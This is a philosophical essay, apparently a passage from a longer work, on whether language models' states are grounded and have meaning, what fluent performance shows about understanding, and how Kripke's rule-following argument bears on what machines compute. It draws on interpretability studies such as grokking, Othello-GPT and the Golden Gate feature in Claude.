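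In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT-4, Harnad holds that none of ChatGPT's words are directly grounded. He argues that indirect grounding through words is "parasitic" on direct sensorimotor grounding, and that ChatGPT has only the words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models represent about 4,400 concepts. The models resembled people on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not on those that do. This is good evidence that a model trained on text has a poorer concept of a horse than a rider has, but weaker evidence that the model's states aren't about horses, since a person blind from birth can talk and think about the colour red.

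In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposed solutions to Harnad's problem and set a stricter test. The designer may not build meanings into the system at the start or import them from someone who already has them. The system may use sensors, algorithms and other resources, as long as none of them already has meaning. Harnad's network fails this test if a person trains it by labelling pictures of horses, because the labels supply the person's own category.

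The condition is reasonable for a theory of how meaning could first arise, but much too strict as a test of whether a particular learner's words have meaning, because a child who learns "horse" from a parent also gets the category from someone who already has it.

### The octopus

The programs Harnad had in mind worked with arbitrary symbols, whereas language models work with vectors shaped by training. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language still cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the two talk about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the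 cable and starts replying to one of the speakers in the other's place.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. It would have nothing useful to say, because it has no idea what the words stand for. Language models now answer such questions well, which weakens this part of the argument. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore retell the story with an octopus whose replies are so good that the castaways may never detect it. Its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. If it signals that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, a castaway may come to believe something false, but the octopus seems to have no view about Barcelona or Spain.

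The story is persuasive partly because it draws attention to the octopus and away from the cable. The signals follow patterns because the castaways live among coconuts and talk about them. On an island without coconuts, the octopus would have learned different patterns, so a causal chain runs from coconuts to its states. We can't tell from the intuition that its messages are empty whether this is the wrong kind of chain or whether the octopus needs something besides the chain.

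### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it. Referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, as when the name "Madrid" refers to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to representations of perception and movement, such as a visitor's memory of the streets. Relational grounding links words to other words, so that "Madrid" gets some of its meaning from its relations to "capital" and "Spain". Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to understand each other, for example by making clear that "Madrid" means the city and not the football club. Epistemic grounding links words to stored information. For example, MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, searched a collection of rules and facts about blood infections before it suggested a diagnosis.

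Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations with other representations. A memory must already be of a particular street, and a database entry must already be about Madrid, before linking a word to either can make the word about the same thing. If a visual memory represents a street by resembling it, then the resemblance grounds the word, rather than the link between word and image. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

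Relational grounding is the most tempting of the four to attribute to language models, because they learn very many relations between words, some of which match relations in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière report, in the first version of their paper, that Liétard and colleagues (2021) tested whether the GPS coordinates of cities could be predicted from language models' vectors. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. A model's vectors may therefore reflect roughly where Madrid is on a map.

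A match of this sort doesn't settle what the vectors are about, because almost any collection of states can be paired with almost any collection of things so that some relation among the states mirrors some relation among the things. A network of words can also be perfectly coherent and still fit more than one world. For example, texts in the imaginary language English* have the same statistics as English texts but a different subject matter. Something outside the network has to determine which world it describes.

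Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that only referential grounding bears on the problem, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relational grounding a larger role. It argues that people's practice of referring to things leaves relational traces in language, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. This is how a model's states come to refer to things, on this account, if they refer to anything. The two positions are compatible as long as the traces are connected to the world through the people who left them. A model would then acquire reference through relations between words, but reference would not consist in those relations.

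### The sensorigraph

Harnad would expect a model trained on sensory data to do better than one trained on text. In the first version of their paper, from April 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière tested this with a thought experiment. Surgeons fit millions of babies with a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything they perceive and every movement they make for the rest of their lives. Engineers then train a network on the recordings. It turns each clip of perhaps five seconds into a vector, predicts the next clip from the ones before, and adjusts itself based on the prediction's accuracy. After training, it can continue any recording so well that nobody could tell the result from a real life.

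This network has as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. Its vectors for "horse" are linked to the sight, smell and gait of horses. But like a language model, it only predicts the next item in a sequence that people produced, and it has had no contact with horses. So if the language model's problem is that it has data about the world instead of contact with it, the new network has the same problem.

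The thought experiment separates the two kinds of grounding, but not all intuitions about it support Coelho Mollo and Millière. They admit that the recordings seem closer to the world than text does, and attribute this to how much information the recordings carry. Harnad could also reply that the network has learned to sort the sensory patterns horses produce and would recognise a live horse as soon as someone connected it to a camera, whereas a model trained on text would have to learn to sort those patterns first. Coelho Mollo and Millière left the sensorigraph out of their 2025 revision, but kept the conclusion that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to refer.

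The revision supports the second half of that conclusion with examples of real robots. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. Nothing that happens to the robot changes the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. This is close to Searle's picture of the man inside the robot. In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these systems' states survive training because they help the robot act successfully. Searle's man gets no such training, so his ignorance is even weaker evidence about these systems.

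### Borrowed content

In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something through a suitable causal connection, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They find such a history mainly in preference training that rewards true answers.

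Language models rely on people for their causal connection to the world. What people write about Spain depends partly on what Spain is like, so a model trained on their texts has an indirect link to the country. People depend on indirect links too, since most have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from the same dependence and conclude that language models "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it, by drawing on content that people have already grounded. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. It represents each proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is the set of worlds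 where Madrid is the capital.

On the human route, a person in some situation h, with her background knowledge and her question, consults reliable texts and interprets them. This yields a set of propositions, P_human(h). On the other route she types a prompt, a trained model produces a string of tokens, and she interprets the string, which yields the set P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

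P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when it contains nothing that a well-informed person couldn't have drawn from the texts. A hallucination is a proposition in the first set that isn't in the second. "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is a hallucination because no reliable source supports it.

This standard differs from truth. If every reliable atlas contained the same misprint, a model that repeated it would say something false without hallucinating. A correct guess that no source supported would still be a hallucination.

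Floridi and colleagues also give a stricter standard for ambiguous prompts. Two people may type "What is the capital of Georgia?", one thinking of the country and the other of the American state. "Tbilisi" is a sound answer only for the first. To be safe, a model must stay within the intersection of the sets P_human(h) for every situation h that leads to the same prompt.

The chatbot's answer that the capital of Spain is Barcelona is a hallucination by the human benchmark. It is also false, because the framework treats one possible world as actual, and in that world the capital is Madrid. Neither standard comes from the model. The framework also represents human experience as an arrow directly from a person's situation to the world, and the model's side has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practices.

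But the mathematics doesn't establish that a model's states lack content of their own. The framework makes the user's interpretation the last step of the model's route, so it can't represent any meaning the output might have without her. This modelling choice is defensible if the aim is to find out when users can rely on an answer. The arrow for experience doesn't settle the question either, because someone who has never been to Spain and looks up its capital in an atlas also relies on texts, and her resulting belief is about Madrid.

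Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state gets its content from whether it has any when nobody is interpreting it. A model that learned from people's texts fails Taddeo and Floridi's test for solving the grounding problem, because it took its meaning from those texts. That is a fair account of how the model's states got their content, but it doesn't settle whether they have content without an interpreter, just as learning "horse" from a parent doesn't settle this for a child.

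A more serious worry is that a language model borrows all its meaning from people. The reader of the atlas has seen other cities and other maps, and Harnad's account requires that some of a learner's words be grounded directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case. Still, it isn't clear why a learner must have some meaning of its own before it can borrow more. Direct contact with the world lets a learner check what others say, which helps greatly in finding out the truth. But being about Madrid is different from being able to check facts about it, and Harnad needs a reason to think that the first requires the second.

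### What grounding leaves open

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. A state that is about Madrid can misrepresent Madrid, so the chatbot's answer might come from an inaccurate state of its own, rather than just being a string that readers find false. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models know what their words mean or have any conception of truth. They draw a comparison with cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Some of these cells respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing that makes people see the outline of a triangle nobody drew, even though there is no edge. The cells misrepresent what is in front of the eyes without understanding edges.

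Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that models, with their unusual training, represent features of the world that don't match human concepts. A state that helps produce the word "Madrid" could then be about something other than the city, and an answer that is false in English might not come from any inaccurate state.

Even if a system's state is plainly about Madrid, the system may not be obliged to get Madrid right. The man in the Chinese Room already has one binding norm, to follow the rules. If he notices that he has misread a rule, he corrects his answer. But if he applies a rule correctly and it gives the characters for Barcelona as the capital of Spain, he sees nothing to correct. If someone then teaches him what the characters for Spain, Madrid and Barcelona stand for, he can tell that the answer is false, because the symbols are now about those places for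 him as well as for the people outside. Whether he changes it depends on whether he takes his job to be telling the truth or following the rules, and knowing what the characters mean doesn't settle that.

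## What fluent performance shows about understanding

Teachers can't observe a pupil's understanding directly, so they judge it by her answers to questions. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed treating machines the same way. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan.

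Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss. Others have argued more directly from performance that if a system gives appropriate answers to an open-ended range of questions that nobody prepared it for, it probably understands them, because nothing else would explain its success as well. The argument therefore depends on rival explanations being worse. The Chinese Room was meant to show that following a program is one such rival, but it leaves the program's workings mostly unspecified. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a rival whose workings are fully specified.

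### A machine that looks up its replies

Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with whatever the two sides have typed so far, and prints the next line. Asked for the capital of Spain, it prints "Madrid", or "Barcelona" if a programmer made that mistake. It would do as well in Turing's test as the programmers could, but the intelligence in its replies is theirs. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, as well as on whether they are appropriate.

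*Meaning and understanding in large language models* describes a small, easily built program that draws "red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can draw only 27 pictures, and few people would say it knows what the sea is.

A lookup table containing every sensible conversation would be impossible to build. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow each token, there would be 10^100 exchanges a hundred tokens long, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can't be answering new questions by looking them up in such a table.

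A model that performs fluently could still be doing something shallow. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary view on which models tally which words tend to follow which and add some rules of thumb. They accept that models do some of this and can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. To find out whether a model does anything else, researchers have to look at how it gets its answers.

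### A network that gave up its table

In one experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are only 12,769 such sums, so a table of answers would have been practical. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

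Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found a method nobody had given it. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

summed over five values of k, the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. For 55 + 71, the correct answer, 13, gets the maximum of 1 on every circle. One circle alone would leave little margin for error. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, and with k = 2, so do 69 and 70. Adding the circles together separates 13 from the rest, because no other answer does well on all five.

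The researchers also disabled this circuit at various points in training, and then disabled everything else instead. They found that the circuit had grown gradually while the networks still relied mostly on memorised answers. A penalty on large parameters then removed the memorised answers, and networks trained without such a penalty didn't grok.

Beckmann and Queloz call this principled understanding, the highest of three kinds they distinguish. They define understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, which lets someone deal with new cases. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding finds a rule behind many facts. The network clearly has the competence this definition requires. But a pocket calculator also applies a general method to sums it has never been given,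 and few people think it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the network found its method, whereas engineers gave the calculator one. Someone who doubts that calculators understand will still ask why the origin of a method matters once the method is in place.

### Stochastic parrots

Turing's phrase about parrots reappeared in 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data based on how likely they are to combine (hence "stochastic", which means involving chance), without reference to meaning. The paper is mostly about the risks of building ever larger models and doesn't list forecasts, but many people took this description to imply that models would do badly wherever no existing text contained the answer.

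That prediction has failed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form x − y = b (mod p), where p is a big enough prime number. It states that even if some choice of values would satisfy 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that the limitations of two known codes, or ways of encoding information, had blocked earlier attempts, and that the AI discovered a new code that gets around them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts before explaining it in a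 three-hour lecture.

This was not an isolated success. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the release contained 722 manuscripts by a single model, which had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt. A system that only recombined phrases could not have done this, unless "recombining" is defined broadly enough to include what mathematicians do.

Defenders of the 2021 paper can point out that it described systems trained to continue text, while developers now also reward models for getting answers right. This is a fair defence, but it means that the paper's description doesn't fit current systems. They can argue more convincingly that this change doesn't affect the paper's claim about meaning. Correct handling of form goes further in mathematics than in any other subject. Yet Lean, the program that checked the Unique Games proof, tests each step by its form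 alone, and nobody supposes that it understands the theorem.

A proof can also be correct without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the Lean code is 17 million lines long and that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. His complaint is about what readers can learn from the proof, so it doesn't show how Claude found it.

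### A board that nobody described

A 2023 experiment tested whether a model trained only on sequences of symbols would represent what the symbols were about. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". It was never given the board or the rules. In Othello, a move flips the colour of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so the record doesn't directly show who holds a square. The training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games, so it wasn't repeating sequences it had memorised.

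They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of all 64 squares from the first network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. A sceptic can reply that a powerful enough probe might compute the board state itself. Similarly, someone who knew enough could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

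Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A far simpler probe, which only checks how far the activity points in a given direction, could then read the board almost perfectly. More importantly, both teams changed the network's internal board. When they flipped a disc on it, the network began to suggest moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. A passive correlation wouldn't have this effect, so the network was using its internal board to produce moves.

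The result has limits. Towards the end of a game, the network relied less on its internal board, and Nanda and colleagues suspect it switched to shortcuts that need less computation. Othello is also a tiny, closed world with no uncertainty. In 2025, however, Yuan and Søgaard found very similar internal boards in larger and more recent language models.

### The bridge inside Claude

Researchers have since found comparable structure in models in public use. In 2024 an Anthropic team broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into many simpler components, called features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input was English text, text in another language or a photograph. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it was unlikely to be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude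 about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz consider whether such a feature is merely a correlate of the bridge. Any system that learns to predict text about the world efficiently will end up with internal variables that match things in the world. Drawing on Yetman (2025) and Williams (2026), they also require that a representation help cause the model's behaviour towards the thing it represents, and that the model use it in a way that explains why it succeeds. The forced feature is good evidence of the causal role but weaker evidence of the second condition, since turning the feature up made Claude worse at answering questions. Swapping countries inside Gemma tests the second condition better, because the altered model kept doing its task and usually named the new country's capital correctly.

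Further work from 2025 found whole procedures in commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, counts the characters in a line and compares the count with the line's length to decide when to start a new one. But the same models also use memorised text and rules of thumb, often combining several methods on one task. Beckmann and Queloz regard this mixture as the main difference from human understanding and think it makes models less trustworthy than their best methods suggest.

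### Defining a term and failing to use it

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* reports that Browning and LeCun compared language models to students who spout their professors' jargon without knowing what they are talking about. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their standard example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but supplied a word that didn't rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme. Asked about the result, it correctly answered that the word didn't fit the rhyme.

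Their reasoning starts with exams. An exam can ask only a few questions about a concept, and it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, a function that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of examples such that any person who gets all of them right must have f*. A model has potemkin understanding when

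f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

An artificial system has "Potemkin understanding" of a concept when it passes an exam that no human could pass without understanding the concept, but still gets the concept wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write its own and edit others. The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They got about 27 percent of the recognition answers wrong, which the paper reports as 55 percent on a scale where guessing would score 100.

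The researchers had the models write an example of each concept and then judge it in a separate conversation, to test whether they had a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. GPT-4o's two responses were inconsistent about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. o3-mini did much worse on another test, in which models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then graded the answers. About a third of its grades were not what they should have been.

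These failures are real, and they show that a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. Calling them potemkins is more doubtful. The formal definition requires only one wrong example outside the keystone set, but a person who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku still knows what a haiku is. To answer the worry that people would fail too, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but scores from people would have been more convincing. The formal definition also assigns each model a single fixed interpretation f. A model that picks its words partly by chance may accept an example on one run and reject it on the next, and the definition can't distinguish that from a misunderstanding.

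### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a benchmark that measures this kind of inconsistency directly. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

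Eighteen models answered the questions. The best five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Random error explains part of that drop, since a model that errs at random 3 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could get right within four tries and what it got right reliably ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

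The figures don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so many of the failures may have more to do with seeing than with understanding.

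The leading models seem unreliable more than incapable, because they succeeded in every group of questions when given four tries. In people, this is roughly the difference between a slip and ignorance. A geographer who says "Barcelona" when she means "Madrid" still knows the geography of Spain. If a chatbot names Madrid on 97 runs out of 100, it is natural to call its occasional "Barcelona" a slip too.

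### Whose mistake it is

Experiments on the chatbot's internal states could test that description. Researchers might find that its states favored Madrid but random sampling produced the less likely word. They might instead find that it had learned to connect Spain's government with Barcelona, or that it was treating the question as a request for a tempting wrong answer. These are different events with different remedies, and Block's table has no states that could distinguish them. So the evidence can settle much about what a system can do and what structure it uses to do it. On both counts, it now weighs heavily against the view that language models only match surface patterns.

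It is harder to show that a mistake belongs to the system. When Claude falsely said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers knew which feature had caused the statement, but that doesn't settle whether the mistake was Claude's own. Beckmann and Queloz note that, on many accounts, having a concept requires a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly, and that this difference can't depend only on what seems correct to whoever applies it. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the application. Claude meets that condition, but so does a misprinted map, because people can assess its errors too. Others appeal to the functions that a model's states acquired in training. That approach would need an argument about functions as well as a discovery about features.

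The network that learned to add shows the difficulty even though researchers understand its mechanism almost completely. Early in training, it gave wrong answers to most of the sums it hadn't seen. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, but the training procedure never scored them. Later the network got those sums right, because a penalty on large parameters favoured a method that also worked for them. Nanda and colleagues could trace how this method formed and replaced the memorised answers, but we can't determine from their measurements whether the network had stopped making mistakes of its own or had simply changed to a way of responding that matches our arithmetic.

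## Rule-following, correctness and the word "ought"

The modular addition network's wrong answers early in training were its own mistakes only if there was a fact about which rule it was following at the time. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that such a fact is very hard to find even for a person doing ordinary sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, so philosophers often credit it to a composite figure called "Kripkenstein".

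### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke chose a low one for convenience.) She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. The sceptic suggests that what she meant by "plus" in the past was quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

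x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has done fits both addition and quaddition. For example, she answered 50 to 20 + 30, and 20 quus 30 is also 50. Her past answers therefore can't settle whether answering 125 or 5 to 68 + 57 continues what she was doing.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and doubts only that Jones meant plus by her word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic also grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. Kripke reasons that if she still can't find a fact that made her mean plus yesterday, there was no such fact, and so nothing makes her mean plus today either.

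Jones will probably say that she learned a method, not a list of sums. She adds the units, carries if necessary and moves on to the tens. But she has used the word "carry" only a limited number of times, so the sceptic can say that she meant something by it that differs from carrying when the sums are larger. Any instruction that explains "carry" is open to the same doubt. Kripke considers and rejects many other candidates, including a mental image, a special feeling of meaning plus and the greater simplicity of plus.

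The puzzle also arises outside arithmetic. Let the "quapital" of a country be its capital in conversations up to the end of yesterday, and its second-largest city in conversations from today on. Suppose a chatbot, asked for the capital of Spain, always answered "Madrid" through yesterday and answers "Barcelona" today. It has named the quapital of Spain every time. We can call today's answer an error by the chatbot's own standard only if something about the chatbot made "capital" stand for capital rather than quapital.

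### Why dispositions do not help

Jones would have answered 125 yesterday if anyone had asked her, so perhaps what she means depends on what she is disposed to say, not just on what she has said. This rules out the original version of quus, but the sceptic can define a new one that differs from plus only for numbers too long for Jones to take in before she dies. She has no disposition to answer questions about those numbers, so her dispositions fit both functions.

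Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that we can imagine the glass near Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers in question. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the ability to be world champion.

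People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function fits Smith's dispositions, then Smith means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. On this theory, a person can't make a regular mistake, because what looks like one would count as a correct answer to some other question.

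A language model's dispositions are unusually easy to write down, because they are the probabilities it assigns to tokens. If its standard of correctness is simply what it is disposed to print, then occasionally answering "Barcelona" when asked for the capital of Spain is not an error, since anyone who knew the disposition would expect it.

In 2020, Jared Warren tried to repair the theory by counting only the answers a person stably gives in the great majority of normal situations, which exclude conditions such as drunkenness and exhaustion. For the chatbot, we might similarly treat random sampling as interference and look only at the most probable answer. But developers choose to have models sample, and we can call sampling interference only if we have already decided that the model is supposed to name the capital rather than produce varied text. Warren's proposal also doesn't obviously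 help with Smith, who may forget to carry when sober and well rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the normativity of meaning points out that the sceptic can also ask why Jones's dispositions should determine her meaning by Warren's principle rather than by one that gives quus.

David Lewis held that what Jones means depends partly on facts outside her. On his view, some properties are more natural than others because their instances really are alike, whatever people think. Quus is less natural than plus because its definition contains an "otherwise", so when Jones's use fits both, she means plus. Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that covers both properties in physics and functions in mathematics. Others object that Jones knows she means plus without working out which function is more natural. The second objection is weaker, since a person can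 know that she is thinking about water without knowing the chemistry that helps determine what she is thinking about.

If Lewis is right, his account settles what machines mean as much as what people mean. A chatbot that answered "Madrid" until yesterday when asked for Spain's capital would have meant capital by "capital", because quapital is a less natural meaning. If it answered "Barcelona" today, that would be an error whatever its developers intended.

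### What a machine computes

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and at greater length in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out his argument from a transcript of one lecture. Kripke argues against the idea that a mind is related to its brain as a program is related to the computer that runs it. On this view, when someone multiplies in their head, their brain is running a multiplication program, and something must make it that program and not another.

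No physical system gives the product of every pair of numbers, so this can't be the test of whether a system multiplies. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs from the right, because it has to remember only the carry, but it can't multiply numbers of any length. A Turing machine can, but because this requires unlimited memory, it exists only as an abstract program. Every real device also sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, so everything a pocket calculator will ever do fits both multiplication and nultiplication.

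A natural reply is that the calculator would give the product if it never malfunctioned or wore out. Kripke's response, which Burgess regards as the most important step in the argument, is that to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics describes only what a device does. A calculator whose worn 8 key registers twice is faulty if someone sold it for doing sums, but works perfectly if someone sold it as a practical joke. So we have to know which program a device is supposed to be running before we can say whether it has malfunctioned. With ordinary machines we can ask the designers, but if a machine fell from the sky there would be nobody to ask.

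The network that learned to add modulo 113 has so few possible sums that it can answer them all, but someone still has to decide what its tokens stand for. If each token stands for the number one higher than usual, the same network, behaving exactly as before, computes x + y − 1.

When the chatbot happens to pick the unlikely answer "Barcelona", it has done exactly what its program requires. It has failed only if its job is described differently, for example as telling the user the capital. Its developers wanted it to do both, and a teacher writing a quiz may want something else. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers and considers the idea that users stipulate what a machine computes, but leaves open which user gets to do so.

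### Stabler's wire

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the standard account of computing needs only a minor elaboration to escape Kripke's criticism without going in a circle. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, describes Stabler's example, which is little more than a wire. If n pulses of voltage go in at one end, n pulses come out at the other. Stabler says that the wire computes the identity function, f(n) = n. On his definition, a system computes f if there are ways of reading its inputs and outputs as numbers, In and Out, such that physical laws guarantee the following. In suitable circumstances, and if the system operates normally for long enough, an input i leads to an output o with

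Out(o) = f(In(i)).

Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and nothing comes out if more go in. Stabler can say that it would carry eleven if it went on operating normally. Ramos-Díaz answers with "quidentity", a function that returns n for any n up to the wire's limit and 0 beyond it. If someone took the wire to a planet whose inhabitants used quidentity, the inhabitants would put in eleven pulses, get none out and conclude that the wire was working perfectly.

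Jeff Buechner had already defended Kripke along these lines in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). To say what a machine computes, we have to ignore its breakdowns, but we can't tell what counts as a breakdown until we know what it computes. By relying on the phrase "operates normally", Stabler therefore assumes an answer to the question he set out to settle.

Stabler could describe normal operation in purely physical terms, for instance by saying that the metal conducts and no pulses are lost. His definition then wouldn't mention the identity function, so it would no longer be circular. But the inhabitants of the other planet can give an equally physical description on which going dead above ten pulses is normal. Physics determines what the wire does under each description, but it doesn't make either description the standard for the wire.

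This doesn't mean that a machine computes whatever anyone says it does. Hilary Putnam once argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, showed how to resist this by requiring the system to have a suitable causal structure. A rock lacks the structure needed to run a chess program. But Kripke's argument needs a much weaker claim than Putnam's. Multiplication and nultiplication programs can agree on everything a calculator will ever do, so its causal structure may rule out nearly all other programs without settling which of these two it runs.

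### Whether brains fare better

If a machine's designers determine what it is supposed to compute, a brain seems to lack a standard that a pocket calculator has, because nobody designed the brain. Some philosophers answer that natural selection can take the designer's place. Burgess adds that even a divine designer wouldn't help us find out what our brains are supposed to compute unless he had told us his intentions.

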